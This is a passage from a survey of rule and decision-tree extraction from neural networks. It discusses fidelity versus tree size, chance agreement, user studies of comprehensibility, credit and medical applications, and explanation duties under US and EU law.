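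Two papers from 2026 use weight penalties to simplify a soft decision tree itself, rather than a separate network. Without such penalties, the tree's nodes combine many features. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* adds an L1 penalty on the feature weights but not on the biases, because they act as thresholds. When the soft tree is hardened, features with negligible weights drop out of its oblique splits. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* compares L1 and L2 penalties with one meant to concentrate each node on fewer features, using trees of 7 nodes for wines and 63 for handwritten digits.

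## How much fidelity is lost when the tree is kept small?

Retraining with a penalty doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. They can only choose how large a tree to extract and accept its fidelity at that size.

Researchers plot fidelity against tree size to see how much fidelity is lost when size is limited. Craven did this for TREPAN on six problems, growing trees to 31 internal nodes and measuring fidelity on test examples after each new node. The extraction method must not have used these examples, because a tree can fit chance patterns in the sample it was built from. They should also be real cases, so that each kind of input appears as often as it does in practice.

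The fidelity lost by keeping the tree small depends on the problem. On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising as the trees grew, so more faithful trees were harder to read. On the exchange-rate problem, fidelity barely changed after the first node.

The total number of antecedents is usually the fairest measure of a tree's size, because a single TREPAN node can hold many conditions and a count of leaves gives the number of rules but not their length.

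A tree's fidelity at a given size also depends on the network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well small trees imitate a network near a single input. Their fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, probably because axis-aligned splits fit curved boundaries poorly. A larger model can also be less faithful. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of states, while a forest whose trees averaged 954 leaves did so in 63.3%.

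### Agreement by chance

Two accurate models often agree even if neither has imitated the other. Suppose a network has accuracy *a*, a tree has accuracy *b*, there are two classes, and the models' errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For TREPAN on heart disease, *a* is 0.845 and *b* is 0.818, so this rate is about 72%. The table compares it with the fidelity that Craven and Shavlik measured. The last column shows how much of the distance between chance and 100% each tree covers.

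| Problem | Expected by chance | Measured fidelity | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 71.9% | 94.1% | 79% |
| Voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 74% |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 44% |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 27% |

The heart and protein-coding trees have about the same fidelity, but most of the protein-coding tree's agreement with its network would occur even if the two had nothing in common except their accuracy.

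The formula probably gives too low a baseline, because different models tend to get the same hard cases wrong. Two models trained separately on the same data therefore usually agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. A stricter baseline is the agreement between the network and a tree trained directly on the data, which Craven and Shavlik do not report.

### Agreement on the network's errors

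Fidelity combines two rates, the agreement where the network is right and the agreement where it is wrong:

F = a · F_right + (1 − a) · F_wrong

Most useful networks are right most of the time, so F_wrong has little effect on the total. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly, and we extract two trees from it.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the 950 cases the network gets right | 940 | 899 |
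| Agreements in the 50 cases it gets wrong | 1 | 42 |
| Fidelity | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy, with two classes | 98.9% | 90.7% |

Tree A predicts better, but it reproduces only one of the network's 50 errors. Tree B has the same fidelity but is much more useful for finding the network's faults. The MofN rules for DNA sequences resembled tree A.

Few papers report the two rates separately. With two classes, however, a reader can work out F_wrong from the published totals. Where the network is wrong, every agreement costs the tree accuracy and every disagreement gains it, so F − b = (1 − a)(2F_wrong − 1). Rearranging gives

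F_wrong = ½ [1 + (F − b) / (1 − a)]

On protein coding, TREPAN's fidelity rose from 92.4% in the 1995 paper to 94.1% in Craven's thesis, and its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.1%. Fidelity was one percentage point higher than accuracy both times, so fidelity on the cases the network misclassified (F_wrong) stayed at about 58%. The whole improvement came from cases that the network classified correctly.

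Fidelity can also be broken down by leaf, as in *ReasonX* (2026), which estimates the probability that the black box agrees with each leaf's answer. If 90% of loan applicants reach leaves with a fidelity of 98% and the rest reach a leaf with 58%, overall fidelity is 94%, but the lender would know which rule to distrust.

*Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) uses a setting to control how closely a copy follows the black box's class boundary, and some copies gained accuracy but lost fidelity. That trade suits what Zhou calls rule extraction using neural networks, which aims for an accurate and readable model, but not rule extraction for neural networks, which aims to explain the network itself.

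### Rules from graph networks

A curve of fidelity against size describes one method with one kind of condition. A recent comparison on graph networks suggests that a different kind of condition can make the tree both smaller and more faithful. These networks classify an object by its own features and those of the objects linked to it. In the Cora dataset, the objects are 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, the features are 1,433 words, and the network assigns each paper to one of seven topics.

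*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) introduces a method called AXSGC. For each paper the network classifies, AXSGC looks for a minimal set of words, in the paper itself or within two citations of it, that guarantees the network's answer no matter which other words are removed. Suppose four words add 3, 2, 1 and −2 to the predicted topic's lead over its only rival. The first word is enough, because the lead is still 3 − 2 = 1 if the other two helpful words are removed. AXSGC then trains a decision tree on the network's answers. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain word is in the paper's set, and at what citation distance.

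The comparison method, LogicXGNN, builds its conditions from the shape of an object's neighbourhood and from thresholds on hidden activations. Both trees had a maximum depth of 12.

| Dataset | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | AXSGC | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 |
| Cora | LogicXGNN | 78.6% | 318 | 9.41 |
| Citeseer | AXSGC | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 |
| Citeseer | LogicXGNN | 76.6% | 445 | 9.64 |
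| PubMed | AXSGC | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 |
| PubMed | LogicXGNN | 69.7% | 153 | 7.62 |

AXSGC had higher fidelity with far fewer rules on all three citation datasets, but under favorable conditions. The method computes each set of words after the network has predicted a topic and keeps words that support that topic, so the tree's inputs contain strong hints about the answer it has to predict. Nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first. The network is also unusually easy to explain because its class scores are weighted sums of the inputs. The PubMed result needs particular caution because Cavalcante and Rocha list the network's accuracy there as 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer.

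Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed LogicXGNN mainly to classify whole graphs, such as molecules. They object that earlier methods measure fidelity on abstract concepts and only afterwards illustrate each concept with a piece of a graph. They therefore measure fidelity on the pieces the user sees, and give each class equal weight. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules, none of the pieces in the rules from an earlier method, GraphTrail, was chemically valid. Those rules never fired, so they put every molecule in the same class, which scores exactly 50% when two classes have equal weight. GraphTrail got that score in all three runs, while LogicXGNN reached 85.3%.

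### Different trees from the same network

Much of a tree's structure can also depend on chance, even when its fidelity is high, because different queries may lead to different splits. The risk is greatest when two tests near the root are almost equally good.

In *Approximation Trees*, Yichen Zhou, Zhengze Zhou and Giles Hooker calculate how many queries it takes to prevent this. Let Δ be the observed difference between the best test and a rival, measured by the drop in the Gini index, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference for a single query. A new sample of *n* queries would give a difference that varies around Δ with variance 2σ²/n. The same test therefore wins again with probability 1 − α if

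n > 2 z² σ² / Δ²

where z is 1.645 for an α of 5%. If σ is 0.3 and the tests differ by 0.01, this takes about 4,900 queries. If they differ by 0.001, it takes about 490,000. The algorithm adds up the risk over all the rival tests and keeps drawing queries until the total is below α or it reaches a limit.

On an artificial problem with five features, all 100 repetitions produced the same five-level tree only when the limit was a million queries per node. The trees agreed with the original model on about 95% of cases, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million did not noticeably improve that agreement. Fidelity therefore does not indicate whether another run would produce the same tree.

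The researchers also shortened an 88-question test for depression, using data from 836 people. With up to 500,000 queries per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree, which uses at most five questions and matches the original model's output about 90% of the time.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) compares whole trees instead of single splits. The method generates 100 candidate trees, groups those that test the same features in the same positions, and adds queries until the best group reliably beats the others. The table shows how often the most common tree of depth 3 appeared in 100 runs.

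| Dataset | 1,000 queries | Split by split, limit of 100,000 | Whole trees, limit of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 14% | 94% |

The breast cancer data include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are all largely measures of size. Many of the competing trees use these features in a different order, so they may be more alike than they look. At depth 7, where a full tree has 127 tests instead of the 7 at depth 3, the extra queries did not make the breast cancer trees more stable.

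When Zhou and colleagues drew each query's features independently, trees of depth 3 became more stable, because the queries covered more of the input space and separated the candidate splits better. But some of the differences between splits may involve combinations of feature values that rarely occur in practice.

The original model in all these experiments was a random forest, so the numbers for neural networks may differ. The methods also keep that model fixed, so retraining the network may change the tree however many queries they use, as it did in Schaaf and colleagues' tests on the Titanic data.

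### When is extraction better than training a tree directly?

The best evidence for extraction is still Craven's thesis, which compares TREPAN with C4.5 and an improved version of ID2-of-3 on six problems. For each problem, the table shows the more accurate of the two trees trained directly on the data, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| Problem | Network accuracy | Best directly trained tree | TREPAN |
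|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5% | 76.2% (37) | 83.2% (24) |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% (7) | 87.4% (106) |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% (35) | 63.3% (26) |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.9% (344) | 93.1% (71) |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 85.3% (258) | 83.9% (69) |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% (15) | 91.3% (30) |

TREPAN was more accurate than the best directly trained tree on five of the six problems, and significantly more accurate than both alternatives on heart disease, telephone faults and protein coding. On those three it also used fewer conditions than the best directly trained tree. On promoters, it was 2.4 points more accurate but used about fifteen times as many conditions. On NETtalk, the directly trained tree was more accurate but used almost four times as many conditions, and Craven attributes TREPAN's lower accuracy there largely to its size limit.

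The gain was largest on heart disease, where the network had the biggest lead over the directly trained trees and the data were scarcest. But Craven chose problems on which networks do better, and the rules that Setiono and Liu extracted had no clear advantage over decision trees.

Extraction also has a theoretical advantage, since it can take far fewer inputs than learning a tree from labels. Boix-Adserà shows that if trees of some kind can match every network in a given class as closely as desired, about log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough to find a tree with an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is about 300 inputs, up to a constant factor, however many trees there are to choose from.

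This count excludes the data needed to train the network, and the theorem does not provide a fast algorithm. The theorem also does not cover the usual case, in which a small tree can only approximate the network. Finding the best approximation can take many more inputs, and for some classes of model no finite number is enough.

Better tree learners could change the comparison, because C4.5, ID2-of-3 and TREPAN are all greedy, whereas newer solvers search for the best tree within a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* proposes using the network's outputs as labels for these solvers. This would show the highest fidelity possible at each tree size on a given sample. The survey also describes an exact method that finds the smallest single tree computing the same function as a random forest or boosted trees. But even checking whether a given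 tree is equivalent to such a model is NP-hard.

The same solvers can train a tree directly on the original labels, which would be a stronger baseline for extraction. Craven's results show that extraction can beat greedy tree learners on suitable problems, but not that it would beat the best directly trained tree of the same size.

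## How is it tested whether people understand an extracted model?

Researchers usually keep an extracted tree small so that people can read it, but few extraction experiments test the tree on human readers. Instead, researchers count rules, antecedents or nodes, or measure depth or average path length, and assume that a smaller model is easier to understand. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) lists other measures for rule sets, such as the number of different features, the length of the longest rule and how much the rules overlap.

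*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Most of the experiments that measure this use trees learned directly from data or rules written by hand. Their results should carry over to extracted models of the same form and size, but the experiments test how well people read a model, not how well they understand the network it was extracted from.

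### One function in three forms

A model's form can matter as much as its size. The lender's first network approves applicants who have a steady income and either no large debt or a home. A tree for this function has three tests. A rule list, in which the reader stops at the first rule that applies, also has three conditions:

1. If the applicant has no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has no large debt, approve.
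3. Otherwise, if the applicant has a home, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision table gives each group of applicants its own column, and a dash means that the feature doesn't matter.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large debt | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Home | – | – | Yes | No |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

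The table has nine conditions, three times as many as the list. But rule 3 of the list, read alone, seems to approve every homeowner, and the reader has to remember that rule 1 has already removed those without a steady income. Each column of the table is complete, so the reader can see immediately that every approved applicant has a steady income.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, plain if-then rules and rules with oblique conditions. Business students classified credit-scoring cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident in their answers when using tables. The students had never used any of these formats, and the models had only two classes, so the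 result may not hold for experienced readers or more complicated problems. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an older experiment with games, in which people preferred trees to tables.

In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates made predictions with five kinds of rule model. They were least accurate with the only model that was an ordered list, perhaps because of its "else-if" structure. The models also differed in length, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

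### What slows down readers of trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed experiment on trees. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, so all respondents knew the subject. Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed all 98 questions, including 19 people with doctorates in data mining and 26 students. Four of the six tasks had correct answers.

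| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The depth of the leaf respondents had to reach affected speed the most. When respondents classified animals, a deeper leaf significantly increased their time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the difficulty they reported in 16 of 18, but it did not affect accuracy. The number of leaves in the whole tree had a weaker effect. This supports using average path length for trees in which people look up one case at a time.

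Ratings of whole trees followed a different pattern. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. The best measure of size therefore depends on whether the reader follows a single path, as a doctor does when looking up one patient, or has to read every path, as an auditor does.

Presentation affected comprehensibility about as much as size did. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant equally comprehensible. On average, they favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92 points, a drawn tree over plain text by 2.31, and meaningful feature names over meaningless ones by 1.54. The last result suggests that people may struggle to understand rules from decompositional methods when those rules refer to numbered hidden units.

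Piltaver and colleagues also found large differences between readers. On the hardest task, finding an unusual property, the experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and the students 64%. But the study tested only small trees, with at most 11 leaves, whereas ECLAIRE produced 30 to 1,485 rules in its six tests.

### What slows down readers of rule sets

Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand to vary one property at a time. The rules were said to describe aliens' food preferences or the medicines that suited them, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one observation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions.

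The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Concepts defined separately instead of written out in the rules | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

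A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "calm or nodding". Each one added as much time as five or six extra lines. Surprisingly, naming the concept and defining it once made people slower than writing it out in full each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect only for recipes, but their p-values are much smaller for medicines, so they may have confused the two.

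None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and those who passed the practice questions could already read the rules, so added difficulty probably slowed them down instead of causing errors. Participants were slower and less accurate on questions that asked whether a change in one observation would alter the result than on other types of question. A refused loan applicant often wants to know the same thing.

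The extra effort that new concepts require matters for methods such as xDNN(ASP), whose rules refer to hidden units, because a reader has to look up each of these conditions. But translating these conditions into input features can greatly increase the number of rules, and Lage and colleagues tested no more than five concepts, so their results do not support translating the rules in deep networks.

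### The dispute over size

In 2000, Michael Pazzani objected that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Later experiments have partly answered him. In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson had students compare pairs of trees and rule sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be easier to understand. Both readings have some basis, because complexity and comprehensibility were clearly negatively related for only one of the two datasets. In a 2014 review, Alex Freitas also criticised using size as the only measure of comprehensibility.

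Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that people may understand a short rule and still not believe it. They call a model justifiable if it fits what the user already knows, and plausible if the user is likely to accept it as an explanation.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility with 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. In the full set of experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments. The participants did not prefer the shorter rules in any of the four domains, and in two they preferred the longer ones. The researchers link this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than the same description with fewer details.

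The content of a rule can also matter more than its length. In earlier work with similar rules, people readily accepted a rule that cities which had hosted the Summer Olympics had a high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule that required at least one music recording and 22 companies, although it also separated the cities well.

These results do not contradict the experiments on speed, because the participants judged single rules rather than whole models and did not have to apply them. Together, the experiments suggest that extra leaves and lines make a model slower to use, but that shortening a rule does not make it more convincing. Plausibility can even be a disadvantage in an extracted model, because people may believe a rule that misdescribes the network.

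### Trees that people can edit

The clearest recent test of whether a tree helps people predict a network comes from *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), presented in April 2026. Their system, CoExplain, extracts a CART tree from a network and lets the user rewrite it. It then turns the edited tree back into a network:

1. Each test becomes two units, one for each outcome.
2. The next layer combines the outcomes along a path with the Łukasiewicz "and", as in Leandro's networks.
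3. The output layer adds up the paths that lead to the same class.

The conversion uses logistic functions in place of sharp thresholds so that gradient descent can adjust the network. If the user asks the system to improve only the thresholds, it retrains only the biases that hold them. The system can also retrain all the weights and extract a new tree, with a penalty for differing too much from the user's version. Part of this penalty is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. As in tree regularization, a second network predicts this number from the weights.

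Chen and colleagues divided 43 people into three groups. One group could only read the tree, another edited it alone, and the third edited it with CoExplain's suggestions. In each of three tasks, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions without and with the tree.

| Group | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
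|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 66.6 → 77.1 | 61.6 → 61.9 | 60.5 → 74.4 |
| Edited alone | 80.6 → 87.5 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 89.2 → 92.8 |
| Edited with suggestions | 81.4 → 91.9 | 80.6 → 87.6 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

Editors also rated their understanding of the AI's decisions higher. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 1.69 when they edited alone and 1.36 with suggestions, compared with 0.31 for those who only read the tree. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editors' predictions and sense of understanding both improved, but they were predicting a different model, because their edits had changed the AI to follow their own rules.

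The design also made the task harder for the read-only group. Everyone first learned guideline rules from one part of the data, but the read-only AI had been trained on another part, chosen to conflict with those rules. The experiment therefore does not show that editing helps people understand an existing network. Editing changed the network considerably. Average accuracy on the original kind of data was 78.9% for the unedited AI, 69.9% after people edited it with suggestions, and 59.8% after they edited it alone.

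The read-only group is more relevant to ordinary extraction. Their scores rose with the tree by 10.5 points on income and 13.9 on heart disease, but by only 0.3 on house prices. Some of the gain may come from having a second try at each case. Across the study, the trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so anyone who simply followed the tree should have scored close to that, but the group scored between 62% and 77%.

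The tree being hard to read is probably not the whole reason, since the trees had at most 16 leaves and Piltaver and colleagues' respondents classified animals with nearly 98% accuracy. One participant in the read-only group complained that having more bedrooms illogically led to a low price. Many participants may have answered from their own expectations when the tree contradicted them. If so, an implausible tree can fail to help even when it is small and faithful.

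### Feeling sure and being right

Other experiments also test whether people understand an explanation separately from whether they can predict the system. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), rules helped people identify which factor had determined a piece of the system's advice, but did not help them learn to predict what it would advise next.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*) tested 200 people on explanations of decision trees and logistic regressions. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it left open. Charts of feature importance and of the boundary between classes were easier to understand than the model itself, but people were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation left the question open.

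The explanations in this experiment described the models accurately, so poor fidelity did not cause the mistakes. With an extracted tree, readers can make a further mistake by treating every fact about the tree as a fact about the network.

### What a good test would measure

A test of an extracted model should ask people to predict the network's answers, not just the tree's. Suppose a tree has fidelity *F* and a reader works out its answer correctly with probability *c*. With two classes and independent errors, the reader's predictions match the network at the rate

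Fc + (1 − F)(1 − c)

If *c* is 97.6%, as in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, and *F* is 85.7%, as for TREPAN on promoters, the reader matches the network only 84% of the time, although a test of reading alone would give a score of 97.6%.

All participants should predict the outputs of the same unchanged network. One group should work without a tree, because people who know the subject can predict an accurate network's outputs well just by giving the right answers. For the same reason, the test should include enough cases where the network is wrong. Another group should use a tree of the same size trained directly on the data, to show whether extraction adds anything.

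Participants should also say how changing one feature would affect the network's answer, and identify questions that cannot be answered from the tree. Comparing their confidence with their accuracy would show whether the tree had given them a false sense of understanding. Where possible, the participants should be the doctors, loan officers or auditors who would use the tree, since Piltaver and colleagues' experts and students differed by 25 percentage points on the hardest task.

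## Has extraction proved useful in credit scoring and medical diagnosis?

In principle, extraction suits credit scoring and medical diagnosis well. The data are usually tables of named features, a small network is often enough, and a loan officer or doctor may have to justify each decision. Researchers have tried extraction in medicine since 1988 and began trying it in lending later, but nearly all of this work has used records of past cases.

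### Rules for lenders

Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, tried three methods on three real loan datasets. The methods were TREPAN; NeuroRule (1995), which prunes a network and extracts rules from its hidden units; and Nefclass, which trains a network whose units are fuzzy rules. One dataset was the public German credit data, with 1,000 loans, and the other two came from Benelux lenders.

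NeuroRule needed only a handful of rules for each dataset. One of its rules for a Benelux lender classes an applicant as a bad risk if four conditions hold:

- The applicant wants the loan for cash.
- The loan runs for more than 12 months.
- The applicant has almost no savings.
- The applicant has been a client for at most three years.

A loan officer can check this rule against experience, and a refused applicant can see what counted against them.

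The rules from NeuroRule and TREPAN classified roughly 70% to 80% of test cases correctly. But 70% of the German borrowers were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would also be right 70% of the time. A lender also needs to know which errors the rules make, because accuracy counts all errors equally and some cost more than others. The documentation for the German data suggests counting a bad loan as five times as costly as a lost good customer. On that scale, approving all 1,000 applicants costs 1,500 units and refusing them all costs 700, even though refusing everyone is right only 30% of the time.

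Baesens and colleagues also turned the extracted rules into decision tables. Every combination of conditions belongs to exactly one column in such a table, so gaps and contradictions between rules are easy to find. In a later experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, decision tables were the format that students read most accurately.

Loan data mix categories, such as the purpose of a loan, with amounts, such as income. Setiono, Baesens and Mues designed an algorithm called Re-RX for such data. It first extracts rules that use only the categories. If a rule makes too many errors, the algorithm trains another network on the cases it covers and adds conditions on amounts. Researchers have since developed several variants and compared them on real credit data.

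### From symptoms to tumour genes

In medicine, the first attempts at extraction produced too many rules. Saito and Nakano's 1988 diagnosis network yielded far more than a doctor could check. TREPAN later did much better on heart disease. Its tree was smaller and more accurate than the best directly trained tree, and it remains one of the strongest clinical results for extraction.

Shams and colleagues' REM-D (2021) and its successor ECLAIRE work on deeper networks. Both groups tested their methods on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset that includes gene activity in each tumour. ECLAIRE's rules for predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors closely matched the network's predictions, but they contain about 134 conditions in total.

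Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe their two METABRIC tasks as prognosis, but neither predicts how a patient will fare. One predicts receptor status, which laboratories routinely measure with a stain, and the other predicts tissue type, which a pathologist can see under a microscope. Rules for these tasks may still help researchers, for example by showing which genes are associated with the receptor, but they would be less useful to a doctor who already has the laboratory result. More practically, REM lets experts add their own rules to the extracted ones.

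### The 2026 NeuroRule

*NeuroRule: Making Black-Box Neural Networks Explainable through Rule-set Evolution* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a system that shares little except its name with the 1995 NeuroRule. The newer system treats the network as a black box and evolves rule sets to imitate it, so it is pedagogical, whereas the 1995 system is decompositional.

The search works as follows:

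1. Start with a population of 100 rule sets.
2. Score each rule set by the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network.
3. Combine rules from high-scoring sets, and randomly change thresholds, conditions or whole rules. Discard changes that produce contradictions, such as an age both below 20 and above 30.
4. Repeat for 200 generations.

Each condition compares a feature with a constant or with another feature, and may first multiply a feature by a number or raise it to a power. When several rules apply to a patient, the system adds up their coefficients for each class and picks the class with the highest total. If no rule applies, the system uses a default rule.

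A second version of the search also selects for short rule sets. It keeps a rule set unless another has higher agreement with no more conditions, or fewer conditions with no less agreement. For comparison, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules in the same way from the original labels, using an earlier system called EVOTER.

They tested all of this on public datasets for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using networks with two hidden layers. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar patients, they divided each dataset into ordinary cases, whose continuous measurements all lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, and extreme cases. They trained the networks only on ordinary cases. The next table averages their accuracy figures (in per cent) over these three settings, with ordinary cases first and extreme cases second in each cell.

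| Model | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 96.8 / 87.8 | 89.0 / 74.7 | 73.4 / 70.2 |
| Rules from labels | 91.3 / 90.9 | 88.6 / 83.0 | 71.7 / 69.1 |
| Rules from network | 92.8 / 92.7 | 88.7 / 84.3 | 71.8 / 70.5 |
| Short rules from labels | 94.4 / 93.0 | 87.9 / 84.5 | 71.7 / 70.9 |
| Short rules from network | 94.2 / 93.1 | 88.2 / 84.1 | 71.8 / 70.6 |

The average number of conditions in a rule set was:

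| Rules | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | 83.6 | 87.5 | 169.6 |
| From network | 58.8 | 108.1 | 133.6 |
| Short, from labels | 3.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Short, from network | 2.0 | 6.2 | 9.9 |

Favouring short rule sets removed more than 90% of the conditions with almost no loss of accuracy, and accuracy rose on the breast cancer benchmark. But two conditions are enough to classify about 94% of ordinary breast cancer cases correctly, so this benchmark hardly needs a network.

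Without the preference for short rules, learning from the network instead of the labels raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points on ordinary cases and 1.5 points on extreme ones. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels. With the preference, the advantage disappeared, and rules from the network were more accurate than rules from the labels in only 8 of 18 comparisons. One reason may be that short rules have too few conditions to fit much noise. EVOTER's three scores on ordinary diabetes cases are identical with and without the preference, which looks like a copying error, but leaving them out does not change the conclusion.

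Kodavanti and colleagues emphasise that the rules handle extreme cases better than the network does. This helps prediction, but it also shows that the rules misdescribe the network. With the middle set at 80%, the network classified 75.9% of extreme breast cancer cases correctly and the rules that imitated it classified 90.9% correctly, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases. Someone who used the rules to learn how the network treats unusual patients would miss many of its errors.

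The extreme cases also come from the same datasets as the ordinary ones. Using the rules at a new hospital, with different equipment and patients, would be a harder test, and these results do not show whether the rules would still work there.

In a third experiment, the researchers assumed that the training data were no longer available. They drew each feature at random from its range, labelled these artificial patients with the network, and evolved rules from them. Compared with rules evolved from real patients, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points on ordinary cases and 2.3 points on extreme ones. The likely cause, which also affected TREPAN, is that the network's outputs for impossible patients are unreliable. An auditor who has the network but no patient records could still extract rules, but they would be somewhat less accurate.

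### What lenders have to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

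The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this right requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release on case C-203/22, 2025).

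The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over only the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that lenders can interpret the output and a person can oversee them. Lenders must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require explanations to take any particular form, such as rules or trees.

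These duties do not fully apply yet, because in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main requirements for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses and gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The deadline for AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

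A private lender's system that is on the market or in use before the December 2027 date must meet the Act's high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring network for years without meeting them, although the duty in the Austrian case already applies. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

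### Would a tree's reasons count?

A lender may use a network to make decisions and an extracted tree to explain them. The US commentary refers to the factors a lender actually considered, and the European judgment to the procedure it actually applied. On a plain reading, the tree's reasons count only where they are also true of the network.

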